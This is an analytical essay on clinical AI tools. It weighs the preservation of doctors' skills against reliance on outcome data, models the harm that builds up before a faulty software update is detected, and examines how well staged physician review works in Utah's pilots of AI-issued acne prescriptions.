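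Chehade's example is one surgeon's recollection, without figures on how patients fared before the newer techniques arrived. It also differs from diagnosis, because a surgeon can usually see that an operation has gone wrong and call for help, while a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from software may not know it is wrong. It is safer to let a skill lapse when its absence would be obvious and another method can replace it.

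People who favour outcomes can also object that process scores, such as counts of completed reasoning forms, become paperwork that doesn't help patients. Some evidence supports this worry. In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, people wrote equally good explanations whether or not wrong advice had misled them. Studies comparing hospitals' processes with their death rates have had conflicting results.

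It is best to keep only the process measures that predict something patients would care about. Mant and Hicks could defend counting aspirin prescriptions because trials had shown that aspirin saves lives. A hospital could look for similar evidence about a reasoning form by planting wrong advice in simulated cases and checking whether doctors with high scores on the form catch more of it. If they don't, the hospital should drop the form.

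### How strong are the reasons for keeping skill?

The most familiar reason to preserve doctors' skill is that software sometimes stops working. Outages will happen, but we can only guess how much harm lost skill would do during them, and it could be small. Suppose a department makes 10,000 decisions a year using a tool that is right 95% of the time but unavailable for 1% of the decisions. Without the tool, doctors are right 85% of the time if they have kept their skill and 75% if they have lost it. Lost skill then causes ten extra errors a year. Avoiding those errors would not justify giving up a large daily benefit, but the calculation changes if outages last for weeks or happen when patients cannot wait.

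Catching the tool's mistakes on the other 9,900 decisions matters much more, because the tool makes 495 errors there. But as in the earlier example of the two clinicians, doctors who wrongly override too much good advice can do worse than the tool alone. Supervising a tool therefore helps only if people are good enough at it, and the evidence on whether they are is mixed. The dermatology physicians who used CORA would have scored higher by accepting all its advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI still followed wrong advice, so learning about AI may not replace the ability to judge the case.

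There is better evidence that skill helps when the tool is weak or broken. In the sepsis experiment, doctors chose better treatments for complex patients than the AI recommended. Allegheny's screeners partly compensated when a software fault made scores too low. Both groups had learned, or at least could have learned, the work without relying on AI. Neither study shows how people who had lost the skill would have coped, but someone who could not assess a sepsis patient would have had little chance of improving on bad advice.

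A tool's accuracy can also drift as patients or record-keeping change. Sánchez cites an independent test of a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The doctors using the model had presumably kept their own skills, yet the problem emerged only when its predictions were compared with outcomes. Drift is a real danger, but this example supports collecting outcomes at least as much as preserving skill.

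The need to train successors may be the most serious reason in the long run, but it has the least direct evidence. Oettl and colleagues regard never-skilling as a greater threat to medical education than deskilling, but they offer no trial showing that it happens. The experiment with high-school students who practised mathematics using GPT-4 is suggestive, but mathematics homework is very different from clinical training.

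Hospitals need people who can judge whether the next version of a tool is good. The sepsis researchers relied on five specialists to rate possible treatments without seeing the AI's output. If nobody learned to treat sepsis without software, a future version of that experiment would have no independent panel. This problem would take decades to develop, but retraining a profession might take just as long. That is a good reason to teach some people to work without the software, but it does not show that everyone needs to learn.

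### When are outcomes enough?

Outcome data already include the cost of poor checking under the conditions in which researchers collected them. Measures of process and skill add most when conditions may change, for example after a software update or the arrival of different patients. An organisation can therefore rely on outcomes alone if they would reveal a new fault before it did much damage. The extra harm before anyone notices is roughly

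H = d × (n ÷ c + r × t)

where d is the rise in harm per case, n is the number of known outcomes needed to detect it, c is the share of outcomes that anyone records, r is the number of cases a year, and t is how many years each outcome takes to appear.

Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and a software update raises interval cancers from 1.55 to 2.33 per 1,000. With the usual statistical settings, detecting the rise takes about 50,000 women screened after the update and as many screened before it. If the programme records every interval cancer but has to wait two years for the results, the harm is

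0.00078 × (50,000 ÷ 1 + 50,000 × 2) = 117 extra interval cancers.

If the results arrived within a month, the figure would be about 42. If they took two years and the programme recorded only half of them, it would be 156. The calculation assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which they often are not.

Five conditions follow from this reasoning:

- Outcomes are prompt, so few people go through the faulty system while evaluators wait.
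- They are complete, so harm does not go unrecorded.
- They are numerous enough for evaluators to separate a real change from luck within a reasonable time.
- People agree on what counts as a good outcome, since otherwise d may measure the wrong thing.
- Failure is recoverable, because 117 mistakes that someone can put right are very different from 117 deaths.

These conditions are matters of degree. It may be reasonable to rely on patchy data when a harm would be minor and quickly reversible, but to check the process even with excellent data when a harm would be rare but fatal. The conditions also concern only what outcomes can reveal. Good results do not fulfill the duty to give people reasons and a chance to respond where they are owed these, as families under investigation may be.

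### Mammography, sepsis and child protection

| Condition | Mammography | Sepsis treatment | Child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Weeks for cancers found; up to years for those missed | Days or weeks | Often years |
| Complete | Mostly, but overdiagnosis stays hidden | Deaths in hospital, yes | No, especially for families nobody investigates |
| Agreed | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Numerous | Yes | Only across many hospitals | Many reports, but few known serious injuries |
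| Recoverable | Sometimes | Sometimes, if doctors notice within hours | Often not |

Mammography comes closest to meeting the conditions. A health service could reasonably adopt AI-supported reading based on MASAI without first proving that radiologists reason as carefully as before. It should still monitor the results, including the cancer detection rate, which is available long before the interval cancer figures. Detecting a fall from 6.4 to 5.0 per 1,000 would take about 45,000 women in each period, or nearly a year in a programme that screens 50,000 women annually. Because that is slow, the service could also inexpensively have radiologists read a small set of test mammograms with known cancers every month, with and without the software. If later research finds that many of the extra cancers detected were harmless, the service will have to reconsider what it counts as success.

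Sepsis is harder, even though nearly everyone values survival and hospitals soon learn whether a patient survived. Patients die for many reasons besides the treatment a tool recommended. Detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 28% would take about 8,100 patients in each group, which usually means a trial across many hospitals. Such a trial could justify using the tool for common kinds of patient, but it could still hide harm to a minority. In the sepsis experiment, the AI looked better than clinicians on average but lost its advantage in some complex cases. Hospitals should therefore review how doctors reason about patients with several failing organs, even if the overall death rate falls. The doctors' habit of giving a small treatment and watching the response also lets them correct some mistakes, but only while they know what response to look for.

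Child protection does not meet most of these conditions, mainly because so many outcomes appear late or are never discovered. An injury to a child or the effects of separating a family may also be permanent. An agency therefore needs evidence about process as well as results. The fall in the index of hospital-recorded harm in the Colorado trial is still a reason to take that county's tool seriously, even though nobody can be sure how the score changed the teams' reasoning.

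### How Utah is withdrawing the doctor

Utah is testing how much human review a simpler decision needs. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's software can issue first acne prescriptions to adults. The software uses facial photographs and structured clinical information to choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The pilot reduces physician review in three stages.

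| Stage | What a physician reviews | What the review can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | Stop a wrong prescription |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Prescriptions already issued, every day | Correct a mistake soon after it happens |
| Final stage | A weekly sample of prescriptions already issued | Reveal a common fault |

In the first stage, the software is a decision-support tool because a physician makes the final decision. After that, nobody decides on the individual prescription before it goes out, so the physician's reasoning no longer protects that patient and instead becomes a way to inspect the software.

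How well this inspection works depends on how common the errors are. The next table gives the chance that the weekly sample includes at least one error, assuming it contains 20 prescriptions.

| True error rate | 100 reviewed | 500 reviewed | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

The early stages should therefore reveal a frequent mistake, but could easily miss a rare one. Even 100 prescriptions with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. The table's figures also hold only if physicians recognise every error. If they notice only half, the chance of catching a 1-in-100 error in the first 100 prescriptions drops from 63% to 39%.

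Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. As with overrides, that figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed, or whether the clinicians would have chosen the same treatment before seeing the recommendation. Utah's older pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, handles disagreements better. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reviewers assess each disagreement for risk using an established scoring procedure. Early data from the State of Utah suggest that most disagreements carried mild risk, and that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, which would make perfect agreement an unreasonable target.

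In another pilot, run by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The software can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first test and nine in the second. Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first test about one time in eight, but would almost certainly fail the second. The stricter test happens after patients have received their prescriptions.

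Software can also keep its agreement rate high by passing difficult cases to people. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received between January and September, according to state data reported in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That may be sensible caution, but evaluators should publish how many cases a system hands over alongside its agreement rate. Otherwise a later version could look worse only because it attempts harder cases.

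Some mistakes would escape even a careful reviewer. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the campaign group Public Citizen, objects that renewing a prescription often means judging whether the patient's condition has changed, a test is overdue or a side effect has appeared. A physician who reviews only what the software collected may be unable to tell. With acne, the physician could similarly miss a different rash that looks like acne in a photograph, or a medicine the patient forgot to mention.

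Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts argue that AI prescribers should meet standards comparable to those for doctors, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. A doctor's licence rests on years of supervised work across many conditions, whereas reviewing a few hundred of an AI's prescriptions tests one narrow task. That narrower test may be enough for mild acne, because patients can see within weeks or months whether their skin has improved, they largely agree with doctors about what counts as improvement, and they can usually stop using a cream that irritates them.

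Completeness is the weak point, because a patient whose acne gets worse may stop using the app. Nolla could contact a random sample of patients after three months, ask for new photographs, and have them assessed by dermatologists who have not seen the original prescriptions. It could also add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions, not tied to any real patient, to the physicians' review queue and count how many they catch. The company has some reason to want this information, because its agreement with the state forbids it to disclaim legal liability for physical or medical harm caused by the software's output.
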